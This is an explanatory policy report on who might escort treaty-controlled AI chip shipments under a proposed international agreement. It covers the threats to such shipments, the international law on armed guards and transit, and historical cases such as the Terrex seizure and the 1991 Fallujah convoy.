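# Choosing escorts for treaty-controlled AI chip shipments

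## What would chip escorts have to protect, and from whom?

A chip escort is a person who travels with a shipment of AI chips to protect it. AI chips are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI systems. No international agreement controls these chips today, but some researchers propose one under which governments would restrain the most dangerous AI development by gathering the chips at sites that inspectors can watch. Many chips would have to travel under such an agreement. Their escorts could be forces of the country where the shipment is, mixed crews from rival states, personnel of a neutral country, staff of an international agency, or private contractors.

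A November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, gives an idea of the rules the guards would work under. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of AI training runs and track chips to enforce the cap. Training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those that use more than 10^22 would need approval.

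Chips come in many models, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it in a declared facility. In April 2026 the institute extended this definition to any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that under the earlier definition, an evader could have spread one training run over thousands of small clusters, each just under the limit.

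### Why chips would move at all

Most of the world's AI computing capacity would stay where it is. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and fairly easy to watch, so under the draft its owner can install monitoring equipment and carry on with permitted work. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents are too numerous to inspect individually, so their chips would move to a manageable number of secure facilities. Owners would keep title to their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The draft has no fixed rule for sites between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, except that chips must leave any facility that its operators cannot secure.

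The number of shipments on the road at once depends on the timetable, and Scher and colleagues give two versions. Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and consolidate every covered cluster. Under Appendix D, authorities register the largest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while the smallest covered clusters take until the second year. If the 120-day deadline governs, nearly all the relocations fall within four months, and whoever supplies the escorts needs a great many at once.

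Chips would also travel for reasons other than relocation. New chips would travel under constant monitoring from the factory to a declared site. The coalition could order a party to consolidate its chips further, or to give up hardware after a violation. The guards' most awkward job would be taking chips from a government that has decided to leave the agreement. Such a government must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either make its covered clusters permanently inoperable or send them abroad to a place that the coalition's leaders approve.

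### Transfer rules in the MIRI draft

The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate chip tracking and inspections, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

Article V contains most of what the draft has on shipments:

- A party must tell the CTB about any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, at least 14 days ahead.
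- The transfer may not begin until the CTB approves it. (Under Article VI, sales and transfers within the coalition enjoy a presumption of approval.)
- Inspectors must have the chance to observe.
- For an international transfer, the party dispatching the chips and the party receiving them work out routing, custody and receipt with the CTB.
- In an emergency a party may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, after which the CTB checks that the move went as reported.

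The CTB may also demand chain-of-custody records, and inspectors get access to transport hubs. During the consolidation period, foreign monitors may accompany the domestic authorities moving the chips. Under Appendix D, international inspectors accompany all major chip transfers by day 100. Scher and colleagues do not define "major", and they give accounting as the inspectors' purpose.

None of these provisions specifies who carries the weapons. The closest passage covers the first day of the agreement, when domestic and international personnel go to the big data centres to stop anyone smuggling chips out, with surveillance aircraft in support. It doesn't specify whether those people are armed, what they may do to a smuggler, or who commands them. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to later annexes, which could include rules on armed protection, though they announce no annex on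 the subject. The wording about accompanying domestic authorities suggests that, by default, local police or soldiers protect the truck while foreigners ride along to watch. But that is an inference from one phrase, and Article V as written would also allow someone else to provide the armed guards.

### Terms

The word "accompany" can cover two quite different jobs, so some definitions are needed before going further.

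- A treaty-controlled shipment is a load of AI chips that moves under an agreement requiring the parties to declare, approve and check the move.
- An escort travels with the shipment to protect it, armed or not.
- An observer travels with it to witness and report, and has no duty to defend it. The inspectors in the MIRI draft are observers.
- Custody is physical control of the chips, and responsibility for them, at a given moment. The driver's employer may have custody while an escort rides behind.
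- The host state is the state whose territory the shipment is on at the time. It is a transit state if the journey neither starts nor ends there.
- A sending state supplies escorts who serve abroad. A status agreement fixes their rights, arms, immunities and legal liability in the host state.

Chips can be lost through seizure or diversion. Seizure means taking them openly, by force or by official order. Diversion means secretly removing or swapping them. Obstruction means blocking or delaying a shipment without taking anything. These differences matter for choosing guards because an armed crew that could fight off a hijacking may be useless against a forged packing list.

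### Who might take the chips

The host government has the best opportunity to take the chips. It controls the roads, the police and much of the paperwork, and it probably owns or can commandeer buildings with enough electricity to run them. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could centralise chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation. A similar order could apply to chips in transit. Their main worry is that a state will pretend to consolidate its chips while sending some of them to a secret project, and they think this fear is strongest between the United States and China. A government looking for a head start would do better to divert chips secretly, because seizing them openly would alert everyone the same day.

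A transit government usually has less to gain, but it can easily cause trouble. Its customs officers can hold a truck over a missing stamp for as long as their superiors want. Under the draft, only the parties at the two ends coordinate with the CTB. Transit countries have no stated part in planning the route, so their governments have little reason to hurry a shipment along.

Rival parties would know a good deal about each other's shipments. The CTB must pass everything it receives, which would include the 14-day notices, to the United States and China without filtering. A rival could also cite Article XII as legal grounds for stopping a convoy. That article allows parties to take "Protective Actions", including interdicting or seizing chip clusters, normally as a last resort and on credible evidence of a forbidden project. The Executive Council would review the action, but it decides by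 consensus, and the United States and China both have seats on it. A Council member could obstruct a shipment more easily by vetoing the CTB's approval of the transfer, which would leave the chips in a warehouse.

The escorts' own government is also a possible threat. Foreign guards answer to that government, which could order them to seize the chips or to let someone else take them. Even if the guards protected the chips faithfully, they would pose some risk to the host country, since they would see roads, depots and the insides of data centres, and could report on them.

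Escorts would also have to protect the chips from criminals, and smuggling is evidence that thieves would find buyers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. This is a rough guess, since the range spans a factor of ten and they give no calculation for it. Even 100,000 smuggled chips would imply an organised trade, with brokers, repair shops and informal resale channels that could also handle stolen chips.

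The smuggling estimate does not measure robbery, because getting chips past export controls is different from hijacking a truck. Demand may also have shifted. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Weak orders for the H200 do not show weak demand for the better chips that the licences exclude. A treaty would change the market again. Once every legal cluster is monitored, a chip that no inspector knows about becomes worth more to anyone who wants to break the rules.

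Insiders can steal chips without weapons or a government's backing. They include drivers, warehouse staff, the technicians who pack the racks, the officials who sign for them, and the escorts. Their natural method is diversion, for instance by swapping working chips for dead ones. The draft partly addresses this by counting broken chips as functional until the CTB coordinates certification of their destruction, so a dead chip still needs an explanation. But each party's register lists serial numbers only "where available". Where they are missing, an inspector can't tell from a correct count whether chips were swapped.

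### One truckload

Suppose a truck carries eight racks, each holding 72 chips of the kind in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system that Scher and colleagues use as an example of a covered cluster. Nvidia rates each chip at roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The H100 manages 989 trillion, so one of the newer chips is worth about 2.5 H100s. A rack weighs around 1.4 tonnes, and eight of them, at about 11 tonnes, are a reasonable load for a large lorry. The cargo is then

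8 × 72 × 2.5 = 1,440 H100-equivalents.

That is more than any single cluster that the draft always requires to be moved. The truck might be collecting from several small owners, clearing out a mid-sized site that its operators could not secure, or delivering new hardware from a factory. At the 2025 price of an H100, the load would be worth about $45 million, but the real figure would be lower because newer chips give more computing for the money.

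A table in the draft lists how long clusters of various sizes would need to reach the training limits. One H100 would take 11,691 days to perform 10^24 operations, and the time falls in proportion as chips are added:

| Cargo | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 operations (prohibited above this) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rack | 180 | about 16 hours | about 65 days |
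| Full truck | 1,440 | about 2 hours | about 8 days |

These times assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision and at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but somewhat optimistic. The times also assume that the chips are installed in a working data centre.

Eight days is short compared with the time the draft's procedures allow. A party that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, and the other side has five days to give one. If the complaint then leads to a challenge inspection, the United States and China must both agree to it, after which the host has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. A training run that began on the day of the theft could be nearly over by then. That would be a serious breach, though not in itself catastrophic. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected AI systems to be dangerous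 with the algorithms of 2025, and by their count between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by the middle of that year. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which would take the chips in this truckload about 24 days. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same number of operations, so the limit's safety margin shrinks over time.

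What thieves could do with a stolen truckload depends on who they are. Eight racks of this type draw about 120 kilowatts each, so together they need nearly a megawatt, roughly what 800 American homes use. They also need liquid cooling, fast network links between the racks, and engineers who can run the system. A gang with a warehouse has none of this and would do better to sell the chips than to run them. It could break the racks up and run them in small batches below the covered limit, but at six chips to a site (15 H100-equivalents) it would need 96 sites, all connected over the internet, with someone to visit and repair each one. MIRI expects that operations of this sort would leak, although the ones it has in mind are far larger, with tens of thousands of sites.

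A state could run stolen racks because it has data centres, or military sites with power to spare. The megawatt they would draw is small enough to escape notice. According to the draft, monitoring electricity use stops being helpful somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites are already unreliable at 1,000. The same state may well own a hundred times as much computing capacity legally, but the stolen racks would add capacity that nobody is watching. Theft by criminals matters mainly as a supply route, since it is only a financial loss until the thief finds a buyer with enough power to run the racks.

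### Where diplomacy stands

No binding agreement requires any of this, and none appears close, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. On 26 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the next meeting by November and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments from the Chinese side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported "no major breakthroughs" at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

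Expectations for the next round were modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI systems and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but the account includes no agreement on the subject. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding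 would work.

But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

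Scher and colleagues outline six stages through which the world might reach and then use their agreement. The first stage includes a joint declaration on responsible AI, and the second includes secure communication channels. The autumn's results amount to parts of these two stages. Governments would start moving chips in the fourth.

### Four tests for an escort

So there is time to consider who should escort the trucks, and there is no official plan to start from. The same four questions apply to each of the five kinds of escort.

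The first test is acceptance, because a crew that Washington or Beijing refuses to admit cannot escort a shipment. The host state and the owners of the chips have to tolerate the crew as well. The second test is legal authority, meaning what the crew may do when someone tries to stop the truck. That depends largely on whose law applies to armed people on that stretch of road. The third is sovereignty, since a government may object to foreign soldiers on its motorways or foreigners seeing inside its data centres even when the law could be made to allow them. The last test is the risk of loss, meaning how far the crew's presence lowers the chance of seizure or diversion by each possible taker, including the crew and its employer.

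## Who may lawfully use force to protect a shipment?

A guard's legal powers depend mostly on where the truck is. Police and soldiers at home use force under their own country's law. Once they cross a border, they have no powers by default, and any they gain normally come from the host state's consent.

The usual authority for this rule is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In its reasoning, the court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The case arose after the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas in August 1926, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey had no right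 to try him, but the court sided with Turkey.

Turkey won because it tried the officer on its own soil, for deaths on a Turkish ship, and the judges found no rule against that. Likewise, a state that sends guards abroad with a chip convoy has wide freedom to make theft from the convoy a crime, and to try a thief who later turns up within its borders. But its guards may not chase the thief through the host state's streets, because stopping a car, searching a driver and holding a suspect are all exercises of state power.

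### What the consent has to cover

Governments usually write their consent into a status agreement, and two templates show what one contains. The United Nations' *Comprehensive Review of the Whole Question of Peace-keeping Operations* (1990) includes the model for peacekeeping missions. The Government of Canada's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1951) gives the text that NATO's members signed in London that year. Both templates suit troops stationed in camps better than guards travelling with a lorry.

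Both templates make it easy for foreign troops to enter the host country, requiring an identity card and a movement order but no visa. A UN force may travel freely around the country, though it has to coordinate large movements with the government. A NATO host may insist on countersigning each movement order, which in practice would give it a say over every convoy.

Article VI of the NATO agreement allows troops to carry arms if their orders authorise it, and requires the sending state to give "sympathetic consideration" to the host's requests about weapons. The UN model has nearly the same rule for troops and UN police on duty. Neither template specifies when anyone may fire.

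The templates give escorts too little power to stop or arrest people. A UN force may detain an outsider only on its own premises, and must immediately hand that person to the nearest host official. NATO military police may keep order in their own camps, but outside them they may work only by arrangement with the host, and only to discipline their own troops. A lorry on a public road is not a camp and could hardly be called premises. An escort under either agreement could therefore carry a rifle but could not stop a suspicious van. A chip agreement would need its own clause for convoys, perhaps with a power to keep people away from the lorry and to hold intruders until the host's police arrive.

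Immunity also has to be in writing. Worster (2013) explains in *Immunities of United Nations Peacekeepers* that anyone who claims to be exempt from the host state's jurisdiction must point to a recognised exception. Under the UN model, only the sending state may prosecute its soldiers, whatever the crime. Host police who catch a peacekeeper committing a crime can arrest the soldier but must then hand them over to the UN. Under the NATO agreement, the two states share jurisdiction. The sending state has the first right to prosecute offences that arise from official duty, and the host has it in most other cases.

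The difference would matter a great deal for spying. Under the NATO agreement, only the host may try people for acts, including espionage, that break its law but not the sending state's. A guard who photographed the inside of a data centre could therefore be tried in a local court under NATO terms, but would face the sending state's courts under UN terms.

Someone also has to pay for damage an escort causes. When foreign troops on duty harm someone in a NATO host country, the host settles the claim and recovers 75 per cent from the sending state. If an escort's negligence led to the loss of the $45 million truckload from the earlier example, and its private owner had a valid claim, the sending state would owe about $34 million. If two sending states were at fault, each would pay 40 per cent and the host 20 per cent, because the host's share is half of each sender's. These are large sums for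 a small neutral country that has volunteered a few dozen soldiers. The United Nations model instead sends claims to a commission of one member from the UN, one from the host, and a chair they choose jointly.

Finally, the parties have to agree on how consent ends. A government can leave the NATO agreement on a year's notice, the same period that the MIRI draft sets for leaving the chip agreement. Guards might have to remove chips from a departing country during that year, so the two notice periods would have to coincide. The UN model lasts until the last peacekeeper has left, and immunity for official acts continues afterwards. Neither template covers a host that withdraws consent while a convoy is crossing its territory, which would leave armed foreign guards there without permission, carrying chips that belong to someone else. A chip agreement would need a rule for that case, such as a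 right to finish the journey or a handover of the cargo to a custodian agreed in advance.

### When a guard may fire

Permission to carry a gun is not permission to use it for any purpose. A guard might fire for four reasons:

- Self-defence is protection against an attack on oneself. Every legal system allows it in some form.
- Defence of others covers the driver, a colleague or a passer-by.
- Defence of property means using force to stop someone taking or damaging things.
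- Defence of a mandate is a peacekeeping term. It lets troops use force against people who are forcibly preventing them from doing the job that the UN Security Council gave them.

The best-known limits on police gunfire are in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). The principles are guidance for governments, not a treaty. They cover police and soldiers who exercise police powers, but they don't mention private guards.

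Under Principle 9, an officer may shoot at a person in self-defence, or to defend others, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. An officer may also shoot to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life, or to stop someone who presents such a danger from resisting arrest or escaping. Protecting property is not one of the permitted grounds. Even on the permitted grounds, an officer may shoot only when less extreme means are insufficient, and intentional lethal fire is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

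Suppose four men stop the truck at gunpoint. The escort may fire if nothing less will save the driver. But if the men let the driver go and drive off with the racks, and nobody is still in danger, the escort may not shoot them just to recover $45 million of hardware. The escort could still block the road or wrestle a thief to the ground, since officers may use force short of firearms when non-violent means fail. Shooting a warehouse worker who quietly swaps chips at a depot would be even more clearly unjustified.

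The danger of advanced AI is a weak legal justification for killing thieves to protect a single truckload of chips. A supporter of the treaty might argue that stealing covered chips could itself be a crime involving a grave threat to life, since the treaty rests on the belief that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale. The argument isn't absurd, because that part of Principle 9 doesn't require the threat to be imminent. But the thieves would still need a data centre and about eight days just to reach the draft's training limit. A roadside killing is hard to call strictly unavoidable when the authorities have a week to find the racks. National law may give a country's own soldiers more room to use force, though they lose it when they cross the border.

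The treaty's drafters could try giving escorts a mandate to deliver the chips. Foreign troops could then use force against an armed gang that blocked the road, even if the gang had not yet attacked anyone. The host state or the Security Council, where the United States and China both hold vetoes, would have to authorize this.

A mandate would help much less against the host government. If customs officers arrive with a detention order, they are acting under local law and aren't threatening anyone's life. Both templates oblige foreign troops to respect that law. Escorts who opened fire would be attacking officials of the country that let them in, and might draw the sending state into an international crisis over a shipment of eight racks. The escorts' safe options are to record the event, protest and call their own government.

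A commander cannot settle the matter with a tougher order either, because under the United Nations principles, obedience is no defence for an officer who knew that an order to use deadly force was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. These legal limits make passive protection more attractive. A heavy container, a second vehicle behind the truck and a remote engine lock can delay thieves without anyone having to decide whether to shoot.

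### One shipment by road, sea and air

The law that applies changes several times on a long journey. Suppose the truckload leaves an inland data centre, crosses a land border to a port in a neighbouring country, sails to another continent with one stop on the way, and finishes the trip by air.

At the land border, the home escort's police powers end and the neighbour's law applies. The soldiers can hand the truck to the neighbour's police or continue under a status agreement. The NATO agreement covers forces passing through a country as well as those stationed there. Units must cross in uniform, and customs officers make special arrangements for them if given notice. Customs officers who seize the visiting force's property must return it to the force's authorities. Under the MIRI draft, private owners keep title to their chips, so this rule would protect the escort's vehicles but not the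 cargo.

A port is part of the territory of the state around it, so local law covers the warehouse, the quay and any ordinary merchant ship alongside. Warships are the big exception. *Law of the sea*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that they have immunity even in a foreign state's internal waters, which include its ports. In October 2012, a court in Ghana nevertheless had the Argentine frigate *Libertad* detained at the port of Tema over claims by Argentina's bondholders. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release the ship, as Dimri recounts, but Ghana had held it until then despite Argentina's stronger legal case.

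After leaving port, the ship passes through the territorial sea, a coastal belt where the state is sovereign. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the treaty portal InforMEA reproduces, gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through this belt as long as they don't threaten the coastal state's peace or security. Weapons practice and intelligence gathering would break that condition, but the convention doesn't list having guards aboard as a violation. Coastal police have limited grounds for boarding a foreign merchant ship that is passing through. They have much more freedom to board a ship that has left one of their country's ports, so a direct route is legally safer than one with stops.

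The *Lotus* judgment held that, apart from special cases such as piracy, a ship on the high seas is subject only to the state whose flag it flies. It would be unlawful for a foreign warship even to send an officer aboard to collect evidence. If the racks are on a container ship registered in Panama, Panamanian law determines what the guards may carry and when they may fire, even if the guards, the captain and the owner of the chips come from three other countries. Choosing an escort therefore also involves choosing where the ship is registered.

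Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service have complete immunity from the jurisdiction of other states on the high seas. A warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry their markings, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. It need not carry weapons, as Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* points out, so an unarmed navy transport would qualify. It is less clear whether a civilian government ship carrying privately owned chips is on non-commercial service, so a chip agreement would ideally settle the point in its text.

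The rules for aircraft are almost the opposite. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Article 3 classes any aircraft in military, customs or police service as a state aircraft, and bars state aircraft from flying over or landing in another country without its authorisation. So a warship may sail past a country's coast under innocent passage, but a military cargo plane has no similar right to fly over the same water, except along some international straits. Civil aircraft on unscheduled flights may generally cross a member state without asking first.

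A chartered civil cargo jet is therefore easier to route, but armed guards might remove that advantage. Article 35 in *Chicago Conference* (2013) bars "munitions of war" from flights in or above a country without that country's permission, and each state decides what the phrase covers. An escort's rifles could well count, and an unfriendly government might even try to classify AI chips as munitions too. If an air force charters the jet to carry soldiers, some states may decide that it is in military service and needs clearance anyway.

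### The Terrex seizure

A 2016 case shows how a port stop can go wrong. Singapore is short of training grounds, so its army ships more than 700 vehicles and other platforms a year to exercises abroad on commercial carriers. Nine of its Terrex armoured troop carriers were returning from Taiwan on a ship of the shipping line APL when it stopped at Hong Kong. Customs officers there ordered the vehicles off and seized them on 23 November.

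Hong Kong's legal ground for the seizure was a missing licence. Its law requires one for every shipment of "strategic commodities", including goods that are only changing ships, according to the Hong Kong Customs and Excise Department. The seizure also had a political side, since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and afterwards warned other countries against military ties with the island (Malay Mail, 2017). Hong Kong Free Press (2017) cited a report by the news agency FactWire that mainland authorities had tipped off the customs officers.

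Singapore didn't contest the licensing rules. In *Oral reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2017), its defence minister, argued that they were a matter between APL and the port. The vehicles belonged to the Singapore government, so in Ng's view they had sovereign immunity, which protects one state's property from seizure by another, even on a commercial ship. Singapore Management University's *Terrex vehicles* (2017) reports a similar opinion from the law professor Eugene Tan, who thought Hong Kong would have to return the vehicles because it followed an especially strict form of state immunity at the time.

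On 24 January 2017, 62 days after the seizure, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) announced that Hong Kong had finished its investigation and would release the vehicles. Hong Kong returned them through the carrier, and they reached Singapore on 30 January. Hong Kong's customs chief continued to justify the seizure under local law. Singapore recovered its property, but Hong Kong did not concede the point about immunity.

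The carrier and the captain were held responsible. At their trial, prosecutors said that the cargo was worth HK$136.6 million and that the vehicles had been labelled as civilian, Customs Today reported. The judge didn't believe that the defendants had missed nine armoured vehicles, which were too big for normal containers and sat on open "flat rack" ones with their tyres showing. South China Morning Post's *Shipping agent APL and Chinese captain fined HK$99,000* reports that APL was fined HK$90,000, while the captain was fined HK$9,000 and given a suspended three-month sentence. The fines totalled less than a thousandth of the cargo's value, which gives a carrier little incentive to check its paperwork.

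A later British case, *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024), supports Singapore's legal argument. A merchant ship sank in 1942 with 2,364 bars of silver that belonged to South Africa. A salvage company recovered the bars in 2017 and brought a claim against the silver itself. The UK Supreme Court held that the silver kept its immunity because South Africa had meant to mint it into coins, a sovereign purpose, and putting it on a commercial ship didn't change that. The ruling is about claims in British courts, though, and a customs officer elsewhere may not feel bound by it.

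Most chips under the MIRI draft would have less legal protection from seizure than the silver or the Terrexes. Companies would own them and keep using them for business, so a transit state could detain them without interfering with another state's property. Governments could fix this by agreeing that treaty-controlled shipments are immune from seizure in transit, whoever owns them. But the agreement would bind only the countries that joined it, and a carrier might stop in one that hadn't.

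Armed guards on the APL ship would have made little difference, because customs officers took the vehicles while enforcing a local law. Singapore already had better precautions for its most sensitive equipment, including chartering a whole ship, requiring a direct route, adding a protection force, and placing a commercial ship under the state's own marine ensign. It had not thought the Terrexes sensitive enough to need them. Ng estimated that shipping everything directly would cost three or four times as much. The extra freight would probably be worth paying for a $45 million truckload of chips, and the direct route and the flag would do more than the guards to prevent an official seizure.

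### Authority by type of escort

Private contractors fit the existing templates worst. The NATO agreement covers civilians only if an armed service employs them directly, which seems to exclude a security company's staff. Governments can add contractors to a status agreement, and DCAF's guidebook *Status of Forces Agreement* has a separate heading for them. The table below assumes that they have not done so. It describes a shipment on land and applies the two templates wherever a chip agreement would need its own rules.

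| Escort | Source of authority | Permitted force | Immunity | Who answers for wrongdoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host state's own forces | National law, within the country's borders | Whatever national law allows | Only what national law gives them | The host state, in its own courts |
| Mixed crews from rival states | Host's consent for the foreign members; national law for any local ones | Defence of self and others; more only if the agreement provides for it | Foreign soldiers: full protection from host prosecution on UN terms, partial on NATO terms | Each sending state for its own soldiers; host courts for local members |
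| Neutral state's personnel | Host's consent in a status agreement | Same as for foreign members of a mixed crew | Same choice between UN and NATO terms | The neutral state, which on NATO terms also pays 75% of damages |
| International agency's staff | The agency's treaty, plus the host's consent | Defence of self and others if armed; defence of a mandate only if they have one | Official acts only, on the UN model for civilian staff | The agency and the host decide together whether to prosecute; a claims commission handles damages |
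| Private contractors | Host's licences and weapons permits | Self-defence and whatever else local law allows a private person | None | The guard and the company, in the host's courts |

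## Can the host state's own forces be trusted?

The simplest escort is the host state's own police or soldiers. They need no status agreement, because local law already lets them carry weapons, close roads and arrest people. They know the route, and if a gang attacks, they can call the nearest barracks for help. Using them also avoids complaints about armed foreigners driving around the country.

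Scher and colleagues already count on domestic law-enforcement agencies to help find existing chips. The officers who locate a small cluster could also escort it to a monitored facility, which would avoid a handover.

Nuclear transport works similarly. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, responsibility for protecting nuclear material inside a country rests "entirely" with that country. The most sensitive material, such as highly enriched uranium in bomb-sized quantities, must travel under constant surveillance by escorts in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack. The convention makes no provision for foreign guards. Syria's army likewise guarded the convoys that took the country's chemical weapons to port in 2014.

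But the convention is about thieves and saboteurs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check under different agreements whether the government itself is misusing the material. Nuclear practice therefore supports using host-state guards mainly where someone outside the host government is counting the cargo.

### Who could do the work in the United States?

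The obvious American candidates are the federal agents who drive nuclear weapons around the country. They work for the Department of Energy's Office of Secure Transportation and have unusually broad authority to use deadly force. Department regulations allow it if it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon, or of a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

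These powers do not cover most AI chips. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department arm its staff and contractors, but they may make arrests only to enforce the Act's own criminal provisions or the laws on US government property in the nuclear agencies' custody. Stealing a cloud company's chips is neither kind of offence. The department owns AI chips in the supercomputers at its national laboratories, and its agents could probably guard those under existing law.

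Congress could amend the Act to cover the rest. Alternatively, the government could take title to the chips by eminent domain and give the department custody, though the MIRI draft leaves title with the owners. The rule on deadly force would need a separate amendment because it covers only nuclear weapons and materials. The office also has only a few hundred agents, and their existing duties already occupy them full time.

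The US Marshals Service would be easier to use. Its deputies have already guarded shipments of COVID-19 vaccine, and when they enforce federal law within a state, they have the same powers as that state's sheriffs. But they would need a federal law to enforce, so Congress would first have to make the agreement's rules on chip transfers enforceable in American courts. State police could help, but most of their powers stop at the state line.

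The army faces tighter limits. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. Soldiers may guard military property, including any chips that the Pentagon owns, and they may lend trucks or aircraft to the police. They could not normally search a van or arrest a thief on a public highway. Less direct work can also be legally risky. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that troops in Los Angeles had broken the Act, partly by setting up perimeters and traffic blockades. The government appealed.

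Congress has made an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act for crimes involving nuclear material. In an emergency, the attorney general can ask for military help, and soldiers may then search and arrest people. Congress has made no similar exception for AI chips. A president could invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows troops to enforce the law when ordinary means fail, but it would be odd to do so for routine truck deliveries. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so willing states could supply soldiers.

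### Who could do the work in China?

China's People's Armed Police fits the job better. This paramilitary force guards prisons, bridges, nuclear facilities and other important sites. The law that governs it, revised in 2020, also lists helping the central bank and defence manufacturers escort shipments among its duties. The list of organisations it can help ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so the government could probably add chip convoys without new legislation.

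The armed police follow the same rules on weapons as ordinary Chinese police. Regulations from 1996 let officers fire, after a warning, at gangs or armed robbers who are taking public or private property. These rules would therefore give a Chinese escort clearer authority to shoot at an armed gang that only wants to steal the racks than the United Nations' principles on police gunfire would.

Since 2018 China's People's Armed Police has answered solely to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and provincial officials can no longer deploy it on their own authority. This would make a national programme of shipments easier to run, but the guards on a Chinese convoy would take their orders from the leader whom the United States would be trying to hold to the agreement. Beijing could make the same complaint about federal agents who answer to an American president.

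### Guards who work for the likeliest thief

The main objection to host guards is that they answer to the government best placed to take the chips. To keep a truckload, that government would have to trick or confront foreign guards, but it could simply order its own police to cooperate. The driver could turn off at a military depot, where technicians would swap the working racks for dead ones, and the truck would arrive a few hours late with its paperwork in order. The government could even stage a robbery, since it would also control the detectives who investigate.

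Loyal guards might still divert a shipment if their government ordered it. Officers who obey may well be doing their duty under local law, and those who refuse could risk their careers or worse. Better training and stricter vetting help against bribery but not against state-ordered diversion, and a well-disciplined force might even be more dangerous because it keeps secrets.

Supporters of host guards rightly point out that a few foreign guards would not stop a government determined to seize the chips openly, because it has an entire army. Their argument is less convincing for secret diversion, which is much harder to hide when some of the escorts work for someone other than the host government.

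### The trucks at Fallujah

Something close to this happened in Iraq in June 1991. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear equipment and hand over anything it could use to make weapons. Iraq had secretly built calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb, and did not declare them.

In late June, an IAEA team led by the American inspector David Kay went looking for the equipment. Iraqi soldiers kept the team out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time the inspectors got in.

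On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military transport site near Fallujah. The guards refused to open the gate. Inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a long column of heavy trucks leaving by another exit. Others drove after it and photographed the loads, which included parts of calutrons. Iraqi troops fired warning shots into the air. The inspectors were unarmed and could not stop or search the trucks.

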